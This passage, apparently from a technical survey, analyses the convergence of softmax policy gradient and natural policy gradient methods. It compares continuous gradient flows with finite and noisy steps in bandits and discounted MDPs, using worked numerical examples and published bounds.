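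The standard inequality bounds the squared gradient from below by a multiple of D. This one bounds it from below by a multiple of D², which is much smaller near the optimum and gives slower convergence. It is also non-uniform, since the factor π(a*) changes with the policy. Mei and colleagues show that a factor of this kind is unavoidable. For example, with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½, the shortfall is close to 1 for small ε, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

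For the flow, the inequality gives dD/dt = −‖∇J‖² ≤ −π(a*)²D². Dividing by −D² turns this into a statement about 1/D, which must grow at a rate of at least π(a*)². If the best arm's probability never falls below c, then

D(t) ≤ 1/(c²t).

Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, proves the 1/t rate for the flow in this way.

For finite steps, the ascent lemma replaces the chain rule. At Mei and colleagues' step size of 2/5, each step raises the reward by at least ‖∇J‖²/5, so 1/D grows by at least c²/5 per step and

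Dₖ ≤ 5/(c²k).

Since k steps cover a flow time of t = 2k/5, this bound equals 2/(c²t), twice the flow's bound. The flow proof carries over to discrete steps with only this factor of two lost. The 1/k rate cannot be improved for step sizes up to 1, because Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then eventually at least Δ²/(6k), where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best.

Both upper bounds depend on c. If the best arm starts as the most probable, its logit gains more than any other because it also has the largest advantage. Its probability then rises throughout the flow and after every exact step, whatever the step size. If all K arms start with equal probability, c is therefore 1/K and the flow's shortfall is at most K²/t. If the best arm does not start as the most probable, its probability can fall before it rises. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that the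 policy converges to the best arm, which implies that c is still positive but does not show how large it is.

### Classical step sizes with many states

The same argument works for discounted problems with several states, but the permitted step size is far smaller. Mei and colleagues use a smoothness constant of 8/(1−γ)³ for rewards between 0 and 1, and set

η = (1−γ)³/8.

At γ = 0.99, η is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so covering one unit of flow time takes eight million steps, compared with 8,000 at γ = 0.9. Because η scales with (1 − γ)³, the condition is severe for long horizons, which are common in reinforcement learning.

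The inequality also has new factors. The constant c becomes the smallest probability that the policy ever gives to the best action in any state, and the bound worsens if the current policy rarely visits states that the best policy visits often. Mei and colleagues therefore require every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Without this condition, the learner can fail to visit a state at all, in which case the gradient for that state's logits is zero and the policy there never changes.

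### Convergence at every constant step size

The classical step-size limits come from the method of proof. Liu, Li and Wei (2024) prove in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* that tabular softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the optimal value for every constant step size, provided every state can be a starting state.

Their starting point is that reward never falls, which is easiest to see in a bandit. Let g(a) = π(a)(r(a) − J) be the gradient for arm a. After a step of size η, the new probabilities are

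π⁺(a) = π(a) exp(ηg(a))/Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. The change in reward is the average of the old advantages under the new probabilities:

J⁺ − J = (1/Z) Σₐ g(a) exp(ηg(a)).

The exponential exceeds 1 when g(a) is positive, which makes the term larger, and is below 1 when g(a) is negative, which makes the term less negative. Each term is therefore at least g(a), and the g(a) add up to zero, so the change cannot be negative. With several states, the same calculation shows that the new policy has a non-negative average advantage in every state, so no state's value falls.

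This reasoning holds only when each action in each state has its own logit. The two-question policy from the first section lost reward at a step size of 0.5 because one parameter controlled both answers.

To obtain a rate, Liu and colleagues define κ as the smallest probability that the policy gives to optimal actions in any state at any point in training. For a bandit with K arms and one best arm, their bound becomes

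Dₖ ≤ (K/(κ²k)) (1 + 1/η).

For general problems with a unique optimal policy, the bound is

V* − Vₖ ≤ (1/k) · |A|/((1−γ)³κ²) · M · (1 + (1−γ)/(ημ)),

where V is the value, |A| the number of actions and μ the smallest starting probability of any state. M measures how much more often the optimal policy visits some state than the starting distribution used for evaluation. A larger η improves the last factor, but κ depends on η as well and may shrink.

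They also prove a lower bound of order 1/k for every constant step size η, so no constant step size gives a faster order of convergence. The constant in this bound shrinks exponentially as η grows, so the bound is probably loose for large η. In the two-arm bandit, the shortfall is eventually 1/(2ηk), which shrinks only as 1/η.

A step size that grows during training can speed up convergence. Liu and colleagues prove geometric convergence when the step size is inversely proportional to the minimum over states of the largest π(a)A(s, a) over actions. In the two-arm bandit, each step then changes δ by the same amount and so divides the worse arm's odds by the same factor. The flow itself converges no faster than before, but each step covers more flow time than the last.

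For bandits without ties, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that sampled gradients also lead to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size.

### A three-armed example

We can infer little about training time from convergence at every step size. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49. The expected reward is 0.46, and the gradient with respect to the logits is 0.0054, 0.22 and −0.2254. One exact step of size 100 changes the logits by 0.54, 22 and −22.54. The second arm's probability becomes almost 1 and the expected reward rises to 0.90, but the best arm's probability falls from 0.01 to about 10⁻¹¹, even though its logit has risen.

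The third arm is now so improbable that the problem effectively has two arms, with a reward gap of 0.1. The formula 1/(2p₀Δ) gives a flow time of about 5 × 10¹¹ for raising the best arm's probability to ½, or about 5.2 billion steps of size 100. The expected reward stays close to 0.9 for nearly all of that time. Here κ is about 10⁻¹¹, and Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the shortfall is below roughly 3 × 10²²/k.

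Gradient flow from the same start also favours the second arm at first, but far less strongly. At t = 100, the best arm's probability is 0.0017. The second arm's logit has risen by about 2.5, compared with 22 after the finite step, because its advantage shrinks as the third arm loses probability. The finite step uses the initial gradient for all 100 units of flow time. The flow's expected reward at t = 100 is 0.895, slightly below the 0.90 after the step, so the large step would look better if judged by reward alone.

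Other step sizes from the same start give the following results.

| Step size | Lowest probability of the best arm | Flow time until it reaches ½ | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 35,000 | – |
| 0.4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 35,000 | 87,000 |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 45,000 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million | 230,000 |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹² | 520 billion | 5.2 billion |

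The classical step size of 0.4 is safe here, but a step size of 20 needs only about a fortieth as many updates. Above 20, performance deteriorates abruptly because the first step changes the logits in proportion to η, and the probabilities depend exponentially on the logits.

### Slow progress along the flow

Even the flow takes 35,000 units of time in this example, so a small step size does not remove the delay. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the worst arm. Near a corner, where the policy almost always picks a suboptimal arm, any worse arm pulls the average reward below the favoured arm's reward. The favoured arm then has a positive advantage and a probability near 1, while the best arm's probability is small, so the favoured arm's logit can rise faster than the best arm's.

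In the three-armed example, when the second arm dominates, the best arm's logit rises at about 0.1π(1). The second arm's rises at about 0.9π(3) − 0.1π(1). The best arm gains ground only if π(1)/π(3) exceeds 4.5. The general threshold, from Mei and colleagues, is

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))).

The ratio starts at 0.02. Under the flow, it reaches 4.5 at about time 9,000, when the best arm's probability is lowest.

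Mei and colleagues show how much convergence time depends on the initial policy, using three arms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 2/5. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy moves towards the second arm and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The steps are small enough for the policy to stay near the gradient flow, so most of this delay is present in the flow itself.

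One remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, rewarding randomness with a weight τ. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient steps of size up to 1/τ then converge exponentially in a bandit. However, they converge to a policy with probabilities proportional to exp(r(a)/τ) rather than to the optimal policy. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and τ = 0.1, the resulting policy picks the best arm only 73% of the time.

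Mei and Osband keep the objective and alter the update. They weight each arm's contribution by a function of its advantage times −log π(a), which nearly eliminates rare arms with negative advantages. In the limit where the weighting discards all negative advantages, they bound the time the flow takes to leave the neighbourhood of a wrong corner by

(4K/(Δε)) log(π(j)/π(1)).

Here j is the favoured arm, Δ is the gap between it and the best arm, and ε = 1 − π(j), with all probabilities taken at the start. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but it also contains 1/ε, which grows without limit as the initial policy approaches the corner. The method would not help after the step of size 100, because the third arm's probability has already vanished, and with two arms left the modified flow initially moves at nearly the same speed as the original. They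 also construct a case with parameters shared between states in which their update gets stuck at a suboptimal policy.

### Exponential time with many states

Starting from equal probabilities rules out the worst delays in a bandit, but not in a problem with several states, because there an action's advantage depends on what the policy does later. An action that is best under the optimal policy can have the lowest advantage while the current policy still chooses poorly in later states, and training then lowers its probability.

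*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) builds a problem around this effect. The main states form a chain, and each has three actions. The optimal action gives no immediate reward but leads towards earlier states in the chain, where good decisions eventually yield a reward close to 1. The other two actions give about half that reward immediately. Until the policy has learned to act well in the earlier states, the optimal action has the lowest expected return of the three.

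The delay compounds along the chain. Suppose state s − 2 needs flow time T to become good. During this time, the probability of the optimal action in state s falls to at most order 1/T. One of the two inferior actions then overtakes the other, which lowers that probability further, to order 1/T^1.5. As in the three-armed example, recovery time is inversely proportional to the probability, so state s needs time of order T^1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 10⁶ becomes 10⁹ after two states and 3 × 10¹³ after four. The first states already take time proportional to the total number of states, because training visits each of them rarely.

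The resulting theorem assumes exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions and a uniform distribution over starting states. For every γ between 0.96 and 1 and every sufficiently large number of states |S|, there is a problem on which softmax policy gradient with η below (1−γ)²/5 needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the problem.

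Li and colleagues state the theorem for finite steps, but it also applies to the flow. The minimum number of steps multiplied by η is a flow time, and neither this time nor the problem they construct depends on η. Since the steps converge to the flow over any fixed flow time as η goes to zero, the flow must take at least that long. Changing the step size within the theorem's range therefore cannot reduce the flow time below this bound.

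This is a worst case on a purpose-built problem, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave the same way. The problem must have at least c(1−γ)⁻⁶ states, or 10¹²c at γ = 0.99, where c is a constant that Li and colleagues leave unspecified. The theorem also covers only step sizes up to (1−γ)²/5, which is 2 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 0.99. Liu and colleagues' proof guarantees convergence at larger step sizes too, but it gives no useful limit on the time because κ can be extremely small.

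## Natural policy gradient with exact gradients

Ordinary softmax policy gradient is slow when the best action is improbable, because each logit moves at a rate proportional to its action's probability. Natural policy gradient removes that factor. In a bandit, its finite steps also follow the flow exactly, whatever the step size.

### The Fisher matrix and the natural gradient

The ordinary gradient is the direction of steepest ascent when we measure distance between parameter vectors. But equal changes in the parameters can change the policy by very different amounts. With two actions, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 increases the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.00003.

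The natural gradient instead uses a distance between policies, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a small parameter change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the policy visits, is about ½ δᵀFδ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix,

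F(θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ].

The direction that gains the most reward per unit of KL divergence is F⁻¹∇J, so the update becomes

θ ← θ + η F†∇J(θ).

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse. The update needs one for a tabular softmax policy because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so F has no ordinary inverse. Kakade introduced this update to reinforcement learning in the early 2000s.

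With two actions and the logit difference x as the only parameter, the gradient of J is p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the reward gap, and the Fisher information F is p(1 − p). The natural gradient is therefore Δ at every value of p.

### The flow for tabular softmax policies

The same cancellation occurs with any number of actions. In a bandit, F = diag(π) − ππᵀ and ∇J = Fr, where r is the vector of rewards. The natural gradient is then r, up to a constant added to every component, which does not affect the policy.

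With several states, the gradient and the Fisher matrix both weight each state by how often the policy visits it, and these weights cancel as long as the policy visits every state. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, derive the result: up to a constant in each state, the natural gradient is A(s, a)/(1 − γ). Since the average advantage under the policy is zero, the probabilities under the flow satisfy

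dπ(a | s)/dt = π(a | s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ).

Many papers omit the factor 1/(1 − γ), which only changes the unit of time. Biologists know the bandit version as the replicator equation, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. It is also called the Fisher–Rao gradient flow, after the metric in which a small change v in the probabilities has squared length Σₐ v(a)²/π(a).

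Under the natural policy gradient flow, the probability of an improbable action grows at the same percentage rate as that of a common action with the same advantage. For two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, raising the better arm's probability to ½ takes a flow time of 4.6 when it starts at 0.01 and 13.8 when it starts at 10⁻⁶, compared with about 54 and 500,000 under the ordinary flow.

### Exact agreement in bandits

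In a bandit the natural gradient r never changes, so the flow moves through the logits in a straight line at constant speed:

θ(t) = θ₀ + tr.

After k steps of size η, the logits are θ₀ + kηr, which is exactly θ(kη). This holds for every η because Euler's method makes no error when the velocity is constant. The steps follow the same path as the flow, improve at the same rate and end at the same policy.

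This exactness depends on using logits as the parameters. The natural gradient flow traces the same policies in any smooth parametrisation, but the policies reached by finite steps depend on the parametrisation. If the parameter is the probability p, the natural gradient for two arms is p(1 − p)Δ. With Δ = 1, a step of size 1 from p = 0.5 gives 0.75, while the flow gives 0.731. A step of size 4 gives 1.5, which is not a probability.

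In the three-armed bandit from the previous section, the best arm's reward is 0.1 above the next best, and its starting probability is 0.01. An ordinary step of size 100 cut that probability to about 10⁻¹¹, while a natural step of the same size raises it to 0.998. The best arm's probability cannot fall under natural steps, because its advantage is never negative when no other arm has a higher reward.

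Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove a rate for this update. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is a unique best arm a*, the shortfall after k steps of any size η > 0 satisfies

Dₖ ≤ D₀ / (1 + π₀(a*)(exp(ηΔ) − 1))ᵏ,

where π₀(a*) is the best arm's initial probability and Δ its lead over the second-best arm. The shortfall thus shrinks exponentially, compared with 1/k for ordinary softmax steps.

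This bound seems to favour large steps. Per unit of flow time, its rate rises from π₀(a*)Δ for tiny steps towards Δ for huge ones, or from 0.001 towards 0.1 in the three-armed example. But all step sizes give the same policy at the same flow time, so the difference comes from the proof, which uses the best arm's initial probability at every step even though that probability rises. Applying the theorem to a single step of size t gives a sharper bound,

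D(t) ≤ D₀ / (1 + π₀(a*)(exp(Δt) − 1)),

which holds for the flow and for any sequence of steps whose sizes add up to t. All of this assumes exact rewards: Mei and colleagues also prove that the same update can settle on an inferior arm when it uses sampled ones.

### Several states

With more than one state, the flow updates the advantages continuously as the policy changes, while a finite step uses their initial values throughout.

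A two-state problem is enough to show the effect. In state 1, the learner can stop, which gives a fixed reward and ends the episode, or continue to state 2. In state 2, a good action gives a reward of 1, a bad action gives 0, and both end the episode. Episodes can begin in either state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The initial policy continues with probability 0.5 and picks the good action with probability 0.1, so the initial value of continuing is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

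State 2 behaves like a bandit, so a step of size 1 gives exactly the same policy there as the flow at t = 1. Both raise the good action's probability to 0.9996, which makes continuing worth almost 0.9. In state 1, the flow uses the value of continuing as it rises, but the step uses only the initial value, 0.09. The result in state 1 depends on the reward for stopping.

| Reward for stopping | Best choice in state 1 | Probability of continuing, flow at t = 1 | Probability of continuing, one step of size 1 |
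|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Continue | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | Either | 0.11 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 | Stop | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

If the reward for stopping is 0.5, the step moves the policy in the wrong direction by lowering the probability of continuing. The flow also lowers this probability at first, but only to 0.36, and then raises it. Further steps of size 1 raise the probability to 0.47 and then 0.98. After that, the steps stay about 1.5 time units behind the flow, so both eventually improve at the same rate. Smaller steps reduce the lag, and ten steps of size 0.1 bring the probability to 0.82 at t = 1.

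If the reward for stopping is 0.95, the step gets closer to the optimal policy than the flow does, because the initial values exaggerate the advantage of stopping and stopping is the right choice. Freezing the advantages can therefore help or harm.

If the reward for stopping is 0.9, stopping and continuing become equally good once the policy is optimal in state 2. The flow converges to a policy that continues 11% of the time, while steps of size 1 converge to one that continues 0.03% of the time. Both policies are optimal, so the same final reward does not guarantee the same final behaviour.

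### Mirror descent and policy iteration

In each state, the finite update multiplies the probabilities by exponentials of the action values:

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1 − γ)).

The same policy solves a small optimisation problem. Among all distributions p over the actions, it maximises

Σₐ p(a)Q(s, a) − ((1−γ)/η) KL(p‖π(· | s)).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) equal to a common constant gives the exponential formula. Optimisation methods of this form are called mirror descent. Ordinary gradient ascent solves a similar problem but penalises the squared distance between parameter vectors. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Action Spaces*, start from the KL version and recover the Fisher–Rao flow by letting the step size go to zero. TRPO (*Trust Region Policy Optimization*) also limits the KL divergence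 between successive policies, and PPO is often described as a further approximation to the same idea.

The KL form leads to an exact formula for the improvement. In their lecture notes, Cen and Chi (2023), in *Policy optimization*, give a version with an entropy bonus, which without the bonus reduces to

V⁺ − V = (1/η) E_s[ KL(π⁺‖π) + KL(π‖π⁺) ],

where s follows the discounted visits of the new policy. Neither divergence can be negative, so an exact natural step of any size never lowers the value of any state. Even the misdirected step in the example raises the value of state 1, from 0.295 to about 0.51, because the policy stops more often and acts better when it continues.

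As η goes to infinity, the KL penalty vanishes and the new policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state. Evaluating the new policy and repeating this update gives policy iteration, a classical algorithm that reaches an optimal policy of a finite MDP in finitely many rounds, whereas the flow only approaches one. In the example where stopping gives a reward of 0.5, policy iteration needs two rounds. The first corrects the action in state 2. Continuing from state 1 then has value 0.9, so the second round corrects the action there.

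A large constant step size does not reproduce this, because the logits accumulate. After k steps they equal θ₀ plus η/(1 − γ) times the sum of the Q values from every step, so the policy favours the action with the highest sum instead of the highest current value. After two very large steps in the example, the sums are 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99 for continuing and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for stopping, so the policy still stops until a third step corrects it. If the second step is ten times the size of the first, the weighted sums are 9.09 and 5.5, and two steps are enough.

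Natural gradient steps therefore imitate policy iteration only if the step sizes grow or the learner chooses each one by a search. Bhandari and Russo proved exponential convergence for steps chosen by exact line search. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) lists later proofs of exponential convergence for geometrically growing step sizes and for constant ones.

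### Rates for discounted problems

The best-known bound for constant steps is by Agarwal and colleagues. For rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform initial policy and any η > 0, Cen and Chi state it as

V* − Vₖ ≤ (1/k) (log|A|/η + 1/(1−γ)²).

Substituting t = kη separates the part due to finite steps:

V* − Vₖ ≤ (log|A| + η/(1−γ)²)/t.

As η goes to zero, the bound becomes log|A|/t for the flow. The second term comes from discretisation. With ten actions and γ = 0.9, it is smaller than log|A| if η is below 0.023. Larger steps still reduce the number of steps needed, until the term 1/(1 − γ)² dominates. For η of at least (1−γ)² log|A|, reaching a shortfall of ε takes at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, or 200,000 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

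Neither form contains the number of states or the smallest probability of an optimal action, the two quantities that make the bounds for ordinary softmax steps so weak. The chain problem of Li and colleagues, on which ordinary steps take exponentially long, therefore does not slow natural policy gradient in the same way.

The 1/t bound is loose in the long run. Once the action values are close to their final values, the gap between the best action's logit and an inferior action's logit grows at a nearly constant rate, so the inferior action's probability shrinks exponentially. Finite steps and the flow then converge at the same rate per unit of flow time, as in the two-state example.

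### Entropy regularisation

The entropy bonus from the previous section, with weight τ, changes the comparison even in a bandit, because it creates a finite optimum that the steps can overshoot. The flow moves the logits at the rate r − τθ, up to a common constant. The distance from the regularised optimum in log-probability shrinks like exp(−τt) under the flow and like (1 − ητ)ᵏ after k steps of size η. These are the formulas for the quadratic objective in the second section, with curvature τ, so a step of size 1/τ lands exactly on the optimum and steps larger than 2/τ diverge.

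For discounted problems, the update is

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1 − ητ/(1−γ)) · exp(ηQ_τ(s, a)/(1−γ)),

where Q_τ includes the bonus from later actions. Cen and colleagues prove that for every step size in the range

0 < η ≤ (1−γ)/τ,

the error in Q_τ after k + 1 steps is at most a constant times γ(1 − ητ)ᵏ. The constant depends on the initial policy but contains no hidden factor that grows with the number of states.

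A short argument gives the flow's rate. Let D be the shortfall in regularised value and K the KL divergence from the current policy to the optimal one, KL(π*‖π), averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Along the flow,

dK/dt = −D − τK/(1−γ).

The combined quantity D + τK/(1−γ) then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt/(1−γ)), because D never increases. Hernandez and colleagues use this argument for systems that evolve in continuous physical time, but it also works for an ordinary MDP.

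As η goes to zero, the bound of Cen and colleagues becomes exp(−τt), whose exponent is smaller than that of the flow's guarantee by a factor of 1 − γ. Lan's proof removes this difference by bounding the shortfall by a constant times max{γ, 1 − ητ/(1−γ)}ᵏ over the same range of step sizes, although the constant also depends on how well the optimal policy covers the starting states. The guaranteed factors for γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1 are as follows.

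| Step size | Cen and colleagues, per step | Lan, per step | Flow over the same flow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 |

For step sizes up to about 0.1, Lan's bound guarantees that the discrete updates converge at the same rate as the flow. For larger steps, it guarantees only that each update multiplies the error by at most γ, however much flow time the step covers. At the largest step size in the range, η = (1−γ)/τ, the old policy's exponent is zero and the update becomes soft policy iteration, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_τ/τ). In the worst case, each iteration only multiplies the error by γ, because improving the policy in one state changes the values of earlier states only after the next evaluation.

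Close to the optimum, though, soft policy iteration converges much faster than the flow, whose error shrinks at a steady exponential rate. Cen and colleagues prove that each step then roughly squares the error, so the number of further steps grows only like log log(1/ε). Müller and Montúfar explain this by showing that the update at this step size approximates Newton's method, which uses curvature to jump directly to the estimated optimum.

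The exponential rates apply to the regularised problem. Its optimal policy can fall short of the best unregularised value by up to τ log|A|/(1−γ), so higher accuracy requires a smaller τ. To bring the shortfall in unregularised value below ε, Cen and colleagues set τ = (1−γ)ε/(4 log|A|). With η fixed, the number of steps is then again of order 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Keeping the number of steps logarithmic in 1/ε requires η = (1−γ)/τ = 4 log|A|/ε, which is about 920 for ten actions and ε = 0.01. The speed-up for the unregularised problem therefore comes from very large steps, which the flow describes poorly.

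### Flows in state-action space

Expected reward J is a complicated function of the policy, but a linear function of the state-action frequencies. The frequency ν(s, a) is the discounted share of time the learner spends taking action a in state s, and J is proportional to Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a). The frequencies that policies can produce form a polytope, a region with flat faces, so finding the best policy is a linear program.

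Müller and Montúfar use this to analyse two kinds of natural gradient. Kakade's version, used so far, measures changes in the policy. A version by Morimura and colleagues applies the Fisher metric to ν itself, so it also measures changes in how often the policy visits each state. Müller and Montúfar show that both flows are gradient ascent on the same linear function and differ only in the metric. Kakade's metric comes from the curvature of the conditional entropy of actions given states, and Morimura's comes from the curvature of the full entropy. They prove exponential convergence for both flows, with and without regularisation. For a related family of metrics, they prove exponential convergence with regularisation but only slower, polynomial rates without it. Their experiments suggest that these unregularised rates are essentially tight.

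Linearity also extends the exact agreement found in bandits. Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, give a proof of a known result: the Fisher–Rao flow of a linear program at time t is the solution of

maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) − (1/t) KL(ν‖ν₀)

over the polytope. Solving this problem once with a penalty of 1/η therefore moves ν along the flow by exactly η, and repeating it k times reaches the flow at kη. The drawback is that each such step requires solving a full planning problem.

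An analogous formula holds for Kakade's flow, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and initial policies in each state that the new policy visits. In the two-state problem with a reward c for stopping, both the flow and this penalised problem give a logit difference in state 1 of

0.9 log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(10t)) − 10ct.

An ordinary natural gradient step uses the same penalty in each state, but it computes the values of later states under the old policy. Using these old values accounts for the whole difference between the flow and the single step in the table above.

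Müller and colleagues use the penalised problem to bound the flow's shortfall by KL(ν*‖ν₀)/t, where ν* is optimal. They also prove that, if the optimum is unique, the shortfall eventually shrinks like t^κ exp(−Δt). The exponent κ depends on the starting point, and Δ depends on the shape of the linear program. In a bandit, Δ is the reward gap, which matches the exact solution. In general, Δ is small if the reward is nearly constant along some face of the polytope, because the flow then leaves that face slowly. Earlier work proved a similar bound with a smaller constant in place of Δ, and the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

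If several policies are optimal, the Fisher–Rao flow converges to the optimal ν closest to ν₀ in KL divergence. The corresponding rule for Kakade's flow explains the 11% in the two-state example. Continuing requires a large policy change in state 2, from 0.1 to 1, so the closest optimal policy mostly stops.

These global rates for unregularised problems apply to the flows. For finite steps, Müller and Montúfar prove only that the regularised update converges fast locally at the Newton step size, so their result does not cover starts far from the optimum.

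### Learning the advantage at the same time

The results so far assume that every advantage is known exactly. In practice, an actor–critic method learns the advantages alongside the policy. The critic estimates Q, and the actor uses the estimates to update the policy. Zorba and colleagues study the flow of an actor and critic with an entropy bonus. Their critic is a linear function of fixed features, trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The actor follows the Fisher–Rao flow with the critic's estimates in place of A.

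The actor's errors depend on how fast the critic learns relative to the actor. Zorba and colleagues bound the shortfall of the best policy found up to time t by a term that shrinks like exp(−τt/2) plus a weighted average of the critic's past squared errors, with the weights on old errors decaying at the same rate. (They omit the factor 1/(1−γ) from the flow, so with exact advantages the bound would shrink like exp(−τt).) To make the second term shrink as fast as the first for every discount factor, they let the ratio of the critic's speed to the actor's grow exponentially with t. For sufficiently small discount factors, the ratio can grow more slowly, and a ratio proportional to √t gives a shortfall of order 1/√t.

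They leave finite steps to future work, and a rough calculation suggests that convergence could be much slower there. A temporal-difference update becomes unstable if its step size is too big, so in a discrete version the ratio can keep growing only if the actor's steps shrink. If the ratio grows like exp(ct), each actor step advances t by an amount proportional to exp(−ct), and n steps cover a flow time of only about (log n)/c. A shortfall of exp(−τt/2) then becomes n^(−τ/(2c)), which is no longer exponential in the number of updates. With the √t ratio, t grows like n^(2/3), and the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/3). The proof also assumes that the features can represent Q exactly for every policy and that the critic's updates involve no sampling.

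Hernandez and colleagues analyze finite steps for policies with a limited number of parameters and a critic with bounded errors. Their update uses the direction w that minimizes the squared error between w · ∇log π and the estimated advantage. If the estimate is exact, w is the natural gradient up to a constant factor, so the method doesn't need to invert F directly.

With step size η, bonus weight τ and a discount rate β per unit of physical time, they bound the combined shortfall after n steps by (1 − τη)ⁿ times its initial value, plus

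2ε₁/β + ε₂/(τβ) + Cη/τ.

Here ε₁ bounds the average errors of the critic and the fit under the optimal policy, ε₂ bounds their mean square during training, and C is a constant independent of η. The bound holds if η is small enough and τη is at most 1.

In the tabular theorem of Cen and colleagues, exact updates converge to the optimum at every permitted step size, with no term like Cη/τ. The Cη/τ term may partly reflect the method of proof, which adds a fixed error of order η² at every step. If the critic is exact and the policy class contains the optimum, the advantages vanish at the optimum and the updates stop, so a constant step size need not leave any error.

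## What sampling noise does to the flow's conclusions

With sampled gradients, the policy-gradient update becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηₖ(∇J(θₖ) + ξₖ),

where ξₖ is the sampling error and ηₖ the step size at step k. The errors average zero, but the policy chooses its own samples. If a few unlucky draws make the policy favour an inferior action, it will mostly sample that action from then on and see little evidence against it.

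### The ODE method

The standard way to compare noisy updates with a flow is the ODE method (for ordinary differential equation). It belongs to stochastic approximation, a theory that Robbins and Monro founded in 1951. The method requires step sizes that satisfy

Σηₖ = ∞ and Σηₖ² < ∞.

The choice ηₖ = 1/k meets both conditions. The first condition makes the total flow time infinite. With ηₖ = 1/k², which violates it, the steps cover a total flow time of only 1.64, so the learner stops wherever the flow would be at about that time.

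The second condition controls the noise. Errors from different steps are uncorrelated, so if each has variance at most σ², the total noise added to the parameters from step m onwards has variance at most σ² times the sum of ηₖ² over k ≥ m. If the full series converges, this bound goes to zero as m grows. The discretisation error also goes to zero because the steps shrink. So from a late enough step, the parameters stay close to the flow for any fixed length of flow time. If the parameters also remain bounded and the stationary points of J are isolated, the parameters converge to one of those points.

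This is weaker than following the flow from the start. The early steps are large and noisy and can carry the learner to a region where the flow leads to a different stationary point.

In a softmax bandit, the logits grow without limit, so the analysis has to track the probabilities, which are bounded. In terms of probabilities, every deterministic policy is a stationary point, even one that always picks the worst arm. In many problems noise pushes a learner away from unstable stationary points, but here the noise dies out as the policy becomes deterministic. *Small steps no more* points out that shrinking step sizes therefore guarantee convergence to a stationary point, but not to the best arm.

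Shrinking steps are also slow. With ηₖ = 1/k, a million steps cover a flow time of 14.4. In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, the flow raises the better arm's probability from 0.5 to 0.96 in that time. Exact gradient steps of constant size 0.4 cover the same flow time in 36 updates.

### Constant step sizes

With a constant step size, Σηₖ² is infinite and the noise never averages out. In the quadratic example with curvature λ, the noisy update is

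θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ + ηξₖ.

Each step shrinks the old variance by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when the variance of θ equals

ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

The flow converges to the maximum, but with λ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the learner keeps fluctuating around it at a typical distance of 0.23. A smaller η reduces this distance but does not eliminate it.

In softmax bandits, by contrast, the noise shrinks as the policy concentrates on one arm, so a constant step size need not keep the policy fluctuating. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) bounds the average squared length of the sampled gradient by 4R²(1 − π_max), where R is the largest possible reward size and π_max is the current probability of the most probable arm. The paper uses this bound to prove that the sampled policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 if η is below a small, problem-dependent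 threshold. The drawback is that the updates also shrink when the policy concentrates on the wrong arm.

### Natural gradients with sampled rewards

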